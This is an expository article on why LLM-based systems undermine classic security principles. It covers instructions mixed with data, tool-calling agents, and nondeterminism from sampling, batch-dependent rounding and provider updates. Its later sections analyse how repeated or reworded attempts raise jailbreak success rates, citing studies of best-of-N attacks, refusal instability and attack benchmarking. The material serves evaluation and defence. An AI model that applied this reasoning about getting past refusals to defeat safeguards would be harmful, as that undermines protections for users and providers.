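# How language-model systems break classical security assumptions: variable outputs, instructions mixed with data, and responsibility split between providers and integrators

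## What conventional software security relies on

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies now build these models into ordinary software such as help desks, mail programs and coding tools. Computer security is the older discipline of controlling who may use the information in a computer, and for what purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), divided the harms that computer security guards against into three kinds of unauthorised act: releasing information, modifying it, and denying its use.

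Many of software security's working principles date from that decade. They suit programs that behave the same way each time, keep instructions separate from data, and have an owner who can fix them. Language models fit that description poorly, partly because of how products use them.

### How an application calls a language model

Such a product usually involves two companies. The provider trains the model and offers it to others, mostly through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The integrator builds a product on that model. (Some laws and standards say "deployer", "downstream provider" or "system operator" instead.) For example, a hypothetical online retailer of household goods builds an assistant that reads each customer's message, looks up the order in question and can issue a refund. The retailer rents the model from a provider, paying by the token,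 rather than training its own.

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, every model of this type continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. The model adds one token at a time to the sequence until it produces a token that marks the end. Its only input for an answer is therefore a single stretch of text, the prompt. In the retailer's case, the prompt holds the retailer's instructions (be polite, refund only lost or damaged goods), the customer's message, and any order record the retailer's software has fetched.

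The software submits these as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI uses "developer" for the integrator's instructions, "user" for what the end user writes and "assistant" for the model's own earlier answers. Elsewhere, the integrator's role is often called "system". A formatting step then flattens the list into one sequence and inserts special tokens, called role tags, to show where each role's text begins. These tags affect the quality of the answer as well as its security. Hugging Face warns that chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

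OpenAI tells developers that its models give developer messages priority over user messages, and suggests thinking of the two as a function (a fixed program) and its arguments (the values it works on). The analogy is helpful for someone writing a first application, but its accuracy matters a lot for security, because in a programming language an argument normally cannot rewrite the function.

So far the model has only produced text, but tools let that text trigger actions. The integrator's request includes a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* includes account look-ups and refunds for lost orders among its examples, so the retailer's design is ordinary. The descriptions go into the prompt as tokens, like everything else. When the model outputs a tool call (the name of a function, with values for its arguments), the integrator's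 code runs the function and sends the result back for the model to continue from. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its guide *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code always runs the function, but that code isn't always the integrator's. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers execute the call, and the integrator usually sees what ran only afterwards.

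An agent is a model in this kind of loop. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe agentic computing as models that repeatedly call tools to work with computer systems on a person's behalf.

The retailer's assistant is a small agent. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle never arrived and gives the order number. The retailer's code puts the message into a prompt and sends it to the provider, which returns a call to the order look-up. The code runs the look-up and sends the whole conversation again with the order record, which shows that the £40 order shipped three weeks ago and has no delivery scan. The provider returns a call to the refund function with the order number and amount filled in. The code passes the refund to the retailer's payment service and makes a third request, which returns a polite reply. The code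 mails this reply to the customer without an employee having read any part of the exchange.

| Part of the assistant | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The retailer, though anyone can write to it | Supplies the customer's message |
| Instructions | The retailer | Set out the refund rules and the tone, in plain English |
| Application code | The retailer | Builds prompts, runs tool calls, repeats the loop |
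| Language model | The provider | Continues the prompt with a reply or a tool call |
| Order look-up | The retailer | Returns the record for any order number |
| Refund function | The retailer | Pays a given amount back on a given order |
| Outgoing mail | The retailer | Sends the finished reply |

The look-up works for any order, including orders the sender of the message did not place. The refund function uses the retailer's credentials at the payment service because customers have none there.

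### Principles from the 1970s

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer at the same time. Its defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for a panel of specialists, pointed out that such defences do not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. The control had to be in whatever part of the system ran the users' programs.

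The panel put its hopes in the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. A simple case is a hardware register that holds the limits of a program's stretch of memory and blocks any instruction that reaches beyond them. Anderson pictured the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. A sound monitor had to meet three requirements:

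1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson then checked a commercial operating system, GCOS III, against the list. The hardware checked memory limits for user programs, but not while the operating system's supervisor was working on a user's behalf, so the check did not run on every access. If the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely. Several successful penetration exercises had already shown that the system was open to tampering.

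Anderson, however, did not think much of such exercises as a way of establishing security. They can reveal flaws, but when a team fails to break in, the state of the system remains unknown. Confidence therefore has to come from examining the mechanism itself. The third requirement is so important because people can only examine a mechanism if it is small.

The trusted computing base (TCB) comprises the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it as the totality of an operating system's access-control mechanisms and treated it as an implementation of Anderson's monitor. The US standards institute NIST defines it slightly more broadly in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. On a phone, the TCB includes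 the operating system but not a downloaded game. Even if the game is badly written or hostile, the operating system prevents it from accessing the banking application's files.

Nibaldi reasoned that if engineers can prove the trusted computing base (TCB) correct, the rest of the system will also conform to the security policy, whatever it contains. But one bad component inside the TCB can undo the whole guarantee, so it matters whether a language model is part of it. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that in many current systems the model has become a central part of the TCB. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should keep the model outside the TCB and treat it as untrusted.

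Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of the two that come up often in arguments about language models is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. A document server built this way checks a reader's permission each time they request a page, so a reader who loses access at noon cannot open another page at 12:01. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the designer must also devise a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, since the system cannot check authority without knowing whose authority to check.

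Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions its job requires. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example of an airline booking system, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but only the boarding agent can also print the full passenger list. The principle limits the damage a mistake can do, though it does not prevent mistakes. This includes what security engineers call a confused deputy, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its authority on their behalf.

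### Three assumptions underneath

These principles assume that a component behaves the same way each time, that commands stay separate from data, and that each flaw has an owner who can repair it. Writers in the 1970s seldom needed to spell out these assumptions. All three are idealisations that ordinary software sometimes violates.

Testing and mathematical proof both depend on repeatable behaviour. Anderson's demand for complete testing makes sense only if the mechanism will keep behaving as it did under test. Nibaldi described a chain of proofs from a model of the policy to a formal specification, then to a program, and finally to machine code. The chain is useless if the machine code then behaves inconsistently. The no-execute bit is a hardware setting that stops the processor from running anything stored in a marked region of memory. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could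 build a defence on it if it worked only with some probability. In their illustration, a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves the other 1% open to an attacker.

Conventional systems do tolerate some variation. Hardware fails, although Anderson assumed in his 1972 model that it would not. He conceded that nobody could guarantee this at the time, but added that such failures had seldom affected security in practice. Programs that run several tasks at once can give results that depend on timing. Passwords rely on chance by design. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would exhaust them in under half a second. The defender can calculate the odds of a successful guess and reduce them by requiring longer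 passwords, since each added letter multiplies the attacker's work by 26.

Anderson's matrix already separates commands from data, with "read" and "write" as permissions on data and "execute" as a permission on programs. Hardware and software have since enforced the same separation at several levels. The no-execute bit enforces it in memory. In databases, programmers use prepared statements to defend against SQL injection, an attack in which outside text becomes part of a command. Prepared statements fix the command's form before any outside text arrives.

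Here too, practice departs from the ideal. Web browsers routinely fetch and run scripts written by strangers, and many other programs accept plug-ins. Christodorescu and colleagues call this dynamic code loading and say it remains a hard problem. The usual answer is to add a second boundary. The browser runs the foreign script in a sandbox, a confined space with few permissions, and applies rules about which sites may supply scripts and what those scripts may read. These rules work because scripts mostly arrive from an explicit address over an authenticated connection, so the browser can identify their source.

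The assumption about ownership is the least technical and was perhaps the weakest from the start. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small and simple so that people could inspect the software line by line, which assumes that someone can read the code and correct it. Anderson saw that users often had no access to such a person. Manufacturers maintained the operating systems that the Air Force used, and the Air Force could not certify that nobody had slipped a "trap door" into one of them. Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having cleared people write those in a secure environment. Like the Air Force then, most businesses today run mainly on code that others wrote. They manage because a flaw in ordinary code can be traced to a particular component. Someone reproduces the flaw, finds the component responsible, and tells its maintainer,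 who changes the code and runs a test to confirm that the flaw is gone. This can take far too long, and sometimes the maintainer has lost interest or gone out of business, but everyone involved can at least agree on what a repair would look like.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Many other systems also break security assumptions, so it matters whether a language-model system differs from them in degree or in kind. The difference is one of degree if an old failure happens more often but the old remedy still works when engineers apply more of it. It is one of kind if the remedy depends on something that is no longer available, such as odds that the defender can calculate, an address that shows where a script came from, or a location in the code where a maintainer can make the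 repair. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that at least the second of these is already missing, because an instruction that reaches an agent through its prompt carries no such dependable evidence of its source.

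## Why the same prompt can produce different outputs

Suppose the retailer runs the message about the missing kettle through its assistant twice, with the same instructions and the same order record. The first run might issue the refund and the second ask the customer to wait another week. Anderson's case for complete testing assumed that a mechanism would behave in use as it had under test, so it matters where this variation comes from and whether anyone can switch it off. It comes from the random draw that picks each token, the arithmetic on a server that many customers share, and changes the provider makes to the service.

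### Sampling

At each position in a reply, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. A small T stretches the gaps between scores and a large T shrinks them. Suppose the assistant has written "Your parcel is probably" and only three tokens are in the running:

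| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| delayed | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| stolen | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting serving software always takes the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and in this example it would always produce "lost".

A small chance of choosing a less likely token at each step adds up over a whole reply. If the most likely token had a 99% chance of being chosen at every step, a 100-token reply would still contain at least one other token about 63% of the time. The model then continues from that token, so the rest of the reply may also differ.

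Sampling is deliberate and, in principle, repeatable. The "random" numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. But an integrator may not have access to the sampling controls. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced in its *Changelog* (2026) that the model accepts no custom temperature and does not report token probabilities, so a retailer using that model cannot request greedy decoding.

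### Arithmetic on a shared server

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random sampling, because the model's token scores shift slightly between runs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 to their sum gives 1.0078. But 1 plus 0.0016 rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far more digits, both orders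 give the same answer.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) argue that the order of addition changes between runs mainly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Yuan and colleagues, like many engineers, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU, the chip that does the calculation. But the operations that generate text almost never add numbers in the order that threads finish, and when He and Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got identical bits every time.

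A GPU is efficient only when all its cores have work. With a large batch, each core can compute one request's sum from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel (the GPU routine for a single operation) splits each sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals. This regroups the additions, which changes the rounding. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another way the batch can affect rounding. Serving software chooses which kernel to run partly by the number of tokens in the batch, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently.

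Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and therefore on other customers' traffic. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic in the sense that processing the same set of requests together would give the same results. But a single customer sends only one of those requests and cannot see the others.

Most rounding differences don't affect the text, but they matter when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each run, and the model then generated the rest of each output from a different preceding text.

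Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical, so batching accounted for all of the variation in this test.

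Variation in outputs can change whether an answer is right. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server running SGLang, an open-source serving program, the answers changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) looked particularly at reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. It tested four small open models at temperature zero on maths and programming problems, under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, running in BF16, varied most. Across the twelve set-ups, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for its score on a set of competition problems and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers.

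The 9 points are partly due to the small size of the test. The competition set has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a larger maths benchmark, MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The text of the replies was much less stable than the scores, and on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems it diverged at some point between set-ups. Individual replies matter more to the retailer than average scores, because each refund depends on a single reply.

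### Making a server repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't change how the work is divided when the load changes. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from a smaller model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. A first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42. The team had made little effort to optimise the batch-invariant kernels.

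*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that the idea went from a blog post to features in vLLM and SGLang in under a year, and that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training of its V4 model. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, the feature is still in beta, and an operator can turn it on with one setting on supported NVIDIA, AMD or Intel hardware. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* warns that the feature may reduce speed and lists the models on which vLLM's developers have verified it.

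Qin and colleagues compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks and the reuse of stored results. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, which is on that list. On Gemma 3 4B, which isn't, changing only the batch altered the logits in 103 of 296 comparisons with one attention kernel and in 54 of 296 with another. A changed logit doesn't always change the chosen token, but an operator can't assume that the setting works for every model. Qin and colleagues also built their own serving engine, with machine-checked proofs that request scheduling cannot affect the logits. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

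Speed has been the main obstacle to wider use of deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It says operators mostly kept the technique for debugging and verification because fast batch-invariant kernels take so much work for each model and chip. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. The gap has since narrowed, at least in research systems. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes, while their own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Their method keeps fast kernels and fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch.

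Another option is higher precision, which makes rounding errors smaller. Smaller errors seldom change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, whether they come from the batch or from a change of GPU. When Yuan and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model in FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 problems produced diverging replies. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. A compromise called LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%, which is a large improvement but doesn't guarantee the same output for any particular request.

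An operator can have both variety and repeatability, although *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and treats variability as essential to how these models work. vLLM's own example sets the temperature to 0.7 and fixes the seed, so the model still samples, and a tester who reuses the seed gets the same text again.

Variation caused by arithmetic therefore seems to differ only in degree from the variation found in conventional software. Engineers know the cause, and a remedy exists whose overhead is shrinking. But the retailer cannot apply it, because whoever runs the server controls the setting.

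### Changes on the provider's side

So far the model itself has stayed the same. On a rented service, that is up to the provider.

Providers commonly offer a model under more than one name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to a snapshot, a particular version of the model. A general name, or alias, refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses. In January 2026 OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a newer snapshot and gave the older snapshot's dated name for customers who still needed it. It also moved the alias chat-latest in June, August and October to keep up with the model in ChatGPT, and advised developers to use other models for production.

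Vendors of ordinary software usually try to flag updates that could break a customer's program. OpenAI's API reference counts changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible, because outputs are "by their nature variable". An integrator who watches only for breaking changes would therefore miss a change in how their assistant decides on refunds.

The usual precaution is to pin a version by calling a snapshot by its dated name. Pinning protects against a moving alias, but the provider can still change the software that runs the model. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, and reported that the weights had not changed. Faster kernels may well round differently, which could have changed the model's choice between nearly tied tokens. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the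 company fixed a fault in how they encoded images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. The published schedule leaves only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 2026 to January 2027. The retailer can postpone a model change by pinning, but eventually has to switch and retest the assistant.

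A provider can route a single request to a different model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses automated classifiers to look for suspicious cybersecurity work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Codex sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model in this area, and that legitimate work often triggered the check. The response's model field and a notice in the product showed the switch. Rerouting began before OpenAI added these notices. A company statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, described them as still planned. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a flagged API request may instead return an error, which an integrator's code can detect.

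Faults in serving are harder to notice. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and runs it on three kinds of chip. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded its answers at overlapping times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
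- A misconfiguration of servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models.
- A compiler bug disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 faults from 5 August to 4 September. Customers were calling the same model by the same name throughout that period. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributed the problems to bugs alone.

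In a second episode, in spring 2026, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Later that month it shipped a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April it added an instruction to keep answers short. The changes did not affect customers who called the API directly.

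The bug had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause. The company also had trouble telling the first complaints apart from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. Sampling and batching make such bugs harder to detect and trace, because when the same prompt normally gives different replies, one odd reply is poor evidence that anything has changed.

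### Identical inputs and similar inputs

Xin and colleagues use a formula that helps to separate these causes. Leaving out a term for their own tuning settings, it reads

y = F(x, s; M, D; B)

where y is the output, x the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment (the serving software and hardware) and B the state of the batch. Sampling varies s. Other customers' traffic varies B, and batch invariance means that F gives the same y for every B. The provider controls M and D. Someone who held all four still would have a deterministic system, in which the same prompt always gives the same output.

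This leaves open what happens when x changes slightly. Qin and colleagues' formal definition of deterministic inference compares only requests with identical prompts, and they note that a system can satisfy it and still give wrong outputs. A cryptographic hash function is deterministic but extremely sensitive to its input. It always turns the same file into the same short code, but changing one letter of the file produces a completely different one.

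Small changes in a prompt's wording can have effects that developers do not foresee. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, they found that the limits had made the agent worse at programming, with a 3% drop on one evaluation for both models tested.

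Conventional programs can also be sensitive to their input, but a programmer can usually find the place in the code where the behaviour changes. If the retailer's own code approves refunds below £50, the line that checks the amount explains why £49 is treated differently from £51. A model has no such line to explain why it refunds a customer whose kettle "never arrived" but questions one whose kettle "hasn't turned up". Without any randomness, the assistant would treat each message the same way every time, but it could still treat the two customers differently. A dishonest customer could exploit this by rewording a refused claim until one version succeeded, and in a fully deterministic system that version would keep working until someone changed the model or the rest of the prompt.

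## What variable outputs do to attack odds and testing

Suppose the retailer's assistant approves 1% of the false refund claims it receives. A tester who sends one false claim will almost always see a refusal, and may conclude that the assistant is safe. But a dishonest customer can resend or reword the claim, and needs only one approval.

### The odds over many attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

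P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

Real attempts may not be independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will make better attempts, which raises the odds. On a fully deterministic server, only a reworded message counts as a new attempt. The retailer can also keep the number of attempts (N) small by passing an account to an employee after three refused claims, if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

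Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack works. Under ASR@N, a case is a success if at least one of N attempts works. Most of the repeated-attempt measurements concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its provider trained it to refuse.

### When some cases are harder than others

The formula gives ASR@N only if every case has the same p. Suppose testers try 100 forbidden requests once each and one works, for an ASR of 1%. Several scenarios have that same average rate. If every request has a 1% chance of working, ASR@100 would be 63%. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest have none, it would be 43%. If the model always complies with one request and never with the other 99, it would still be 1%. Whenever the cases differ, putting the average into the formula overstates ASR@N, because extra attempts on an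 easy case don't raise ASR@N once one has succeeded.

The average gives the right odds for an attacker who picks a new case at random for each attempt and doesn't care which one succeeds, such as a fraudster who will take a refund on any order. An attacker who wants one particular customer's address faces the p for that case instead.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle these differences by assuming that success rates across cases follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). A small α means that many cases have rates close to zero. A case with rate θ withstands N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N, and averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of cases still standing:

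1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−α), which leaves a simpler law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives a constant of Γ(4.4)/Γ(4), or about 1.69. At N = 100, N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so about 27% of cases survive and ASR@100 is 73%. At N = 1,000, ASR is 89%. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the surviving cases. The table uses the exact expression to compare these results with those for a set of cases that all have the same average rate.

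| Attempts per case | Every case at 9.1% | Rates spread with α = 0.4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

The simple law is within half a percentage point of the exact expression at 100 attempts, but at 10 attempts it gives 33%, while the exact value is 41%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for small N.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which are models that decide whether a reply counts as harmful. For each of the twelve combinations they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. They then tried to predict ASR@1,000 from only 100 attempts per request. Their best estimator starts from the measured ASR@100 and uses the fitted α to extrapolate:

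ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

where n is the number of attempts already made. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A baseline that put each request's own observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N was off by 12.04 points.

The baseline's predictions were too low. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its observed success rate is zero, and the baseline predicts that any number of further attempts will fail too. Some of those requests have a true success rate of perhaps 1 in 500, so an attack will probably succeed within 1,000 attempts. The difference was large for an attack that randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, its true ASR@1,000 was 92.6%. The baseline predicted 77.2% and the new estimator 89.4%.

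That same scrambling attack did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attack model, on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A company that ranks threats by single attempts could therefore defend first against the attack that is less effective over repeated attempts.

The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. It also implies that every request has some chance of success, so predicted ASR always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a share π of requests never succeeds and ASR levels off at 1 − π. Knowing π would help a defender, but a few hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in 10,000.

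### How often refusals change

These formulas matter only if models refuse a request on one occasion and comply on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies.

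Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of requests changed label across the five seeds. At temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, 5% to 12% still changed. Larsen attributes these changes to server arithmetic and inconsistency in the judge. For one model, Larsen traced at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 to the judge alone.

A changed label often meant a move between refusal and partial compliance rather than a complete failure. Changes were also more common where the rules are unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

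For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when a test combines several temperatures. Those sample sizes are enough to learn a model's usual answer, but they can miss the rare compliant reply that an attacker needs. A request that the model refuses 18 times out of 20 counts as stable in this study, although an attacker who kept repeating it would need only ten attempts on average to get a compliant reply.

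The batch can also change whether a model refuses, since other customers' traffic alters the rounding on a shared server. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this at temperature zero in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. When only the batch conditions changed, the automated scorer's label changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused in different words. This cut the estimated rate to about 0.16%. The correction rests on one person's reading, but it shows that scoring errors can triple a small measured rate.

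An extension to 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety prompts more than ordinary ones. The rate of changed safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, but how often batching changed a model's text did, with a correlation of 0.91. An operator could therefore use that frequency as a simple screening test.

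Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect prompts on one server. The standard version of vLLM reproduced 22 changed labels. With batch-invariant kernels switched on, none of the 55 prompts produced any change. This is good evidence that batching caused those 22 changes, but the test covered only small models on one type of GPU.

In these small models, then, batching changes far fewer refusals than sampling does. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but those differences don't easily explain a gap between a fraction of a percent and well over ten percent.

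### Once, or every time

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the number of allowed answers can matter. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model. With one answer per request, none succeeded. When they collected 100 answers to each unchanged request at temperature 0.8, the default in the software they used, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made harmful answers less likely without ruling them out.

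The size of the increase depends heavily on how replies are judged. The rate was 100% under a keyword check, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 80% under a trained classifier. An informal reading by hand suggested about 42%. Some of the replies that the keyword check counted as successes were incoherent.

Repeated sampling also raises the chance that a judge's mistake is counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never misbehaves will show a false "success" on about 63% of requests after 100 answers each. The same formula gives the attacker's odds. A high ASR@100 therefore needs a careful check of the replies that were marked harmful.

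The number of answers allowed per request can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the Vicuna model, one based on nested fiction and one based on rewriting the request. When the fiction attack had one answer per request and the rewriting attack had up to 25, rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both had at most five, the fiction attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The five-answer limit also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

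In all of these figures, a case is a success if the attack works at least once. A stricter standard requires it to work every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all succeed with probability p^k. With p = 50% and ten attempts, the attack has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for the strict standard in *The Great Pretender*. They say published jailbreaks often fail when tried again, and conclude that published success rates are inflated. In their tests on five open models, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, an attack that uses a second model to refine its prompts, fell from 96% to 80%.

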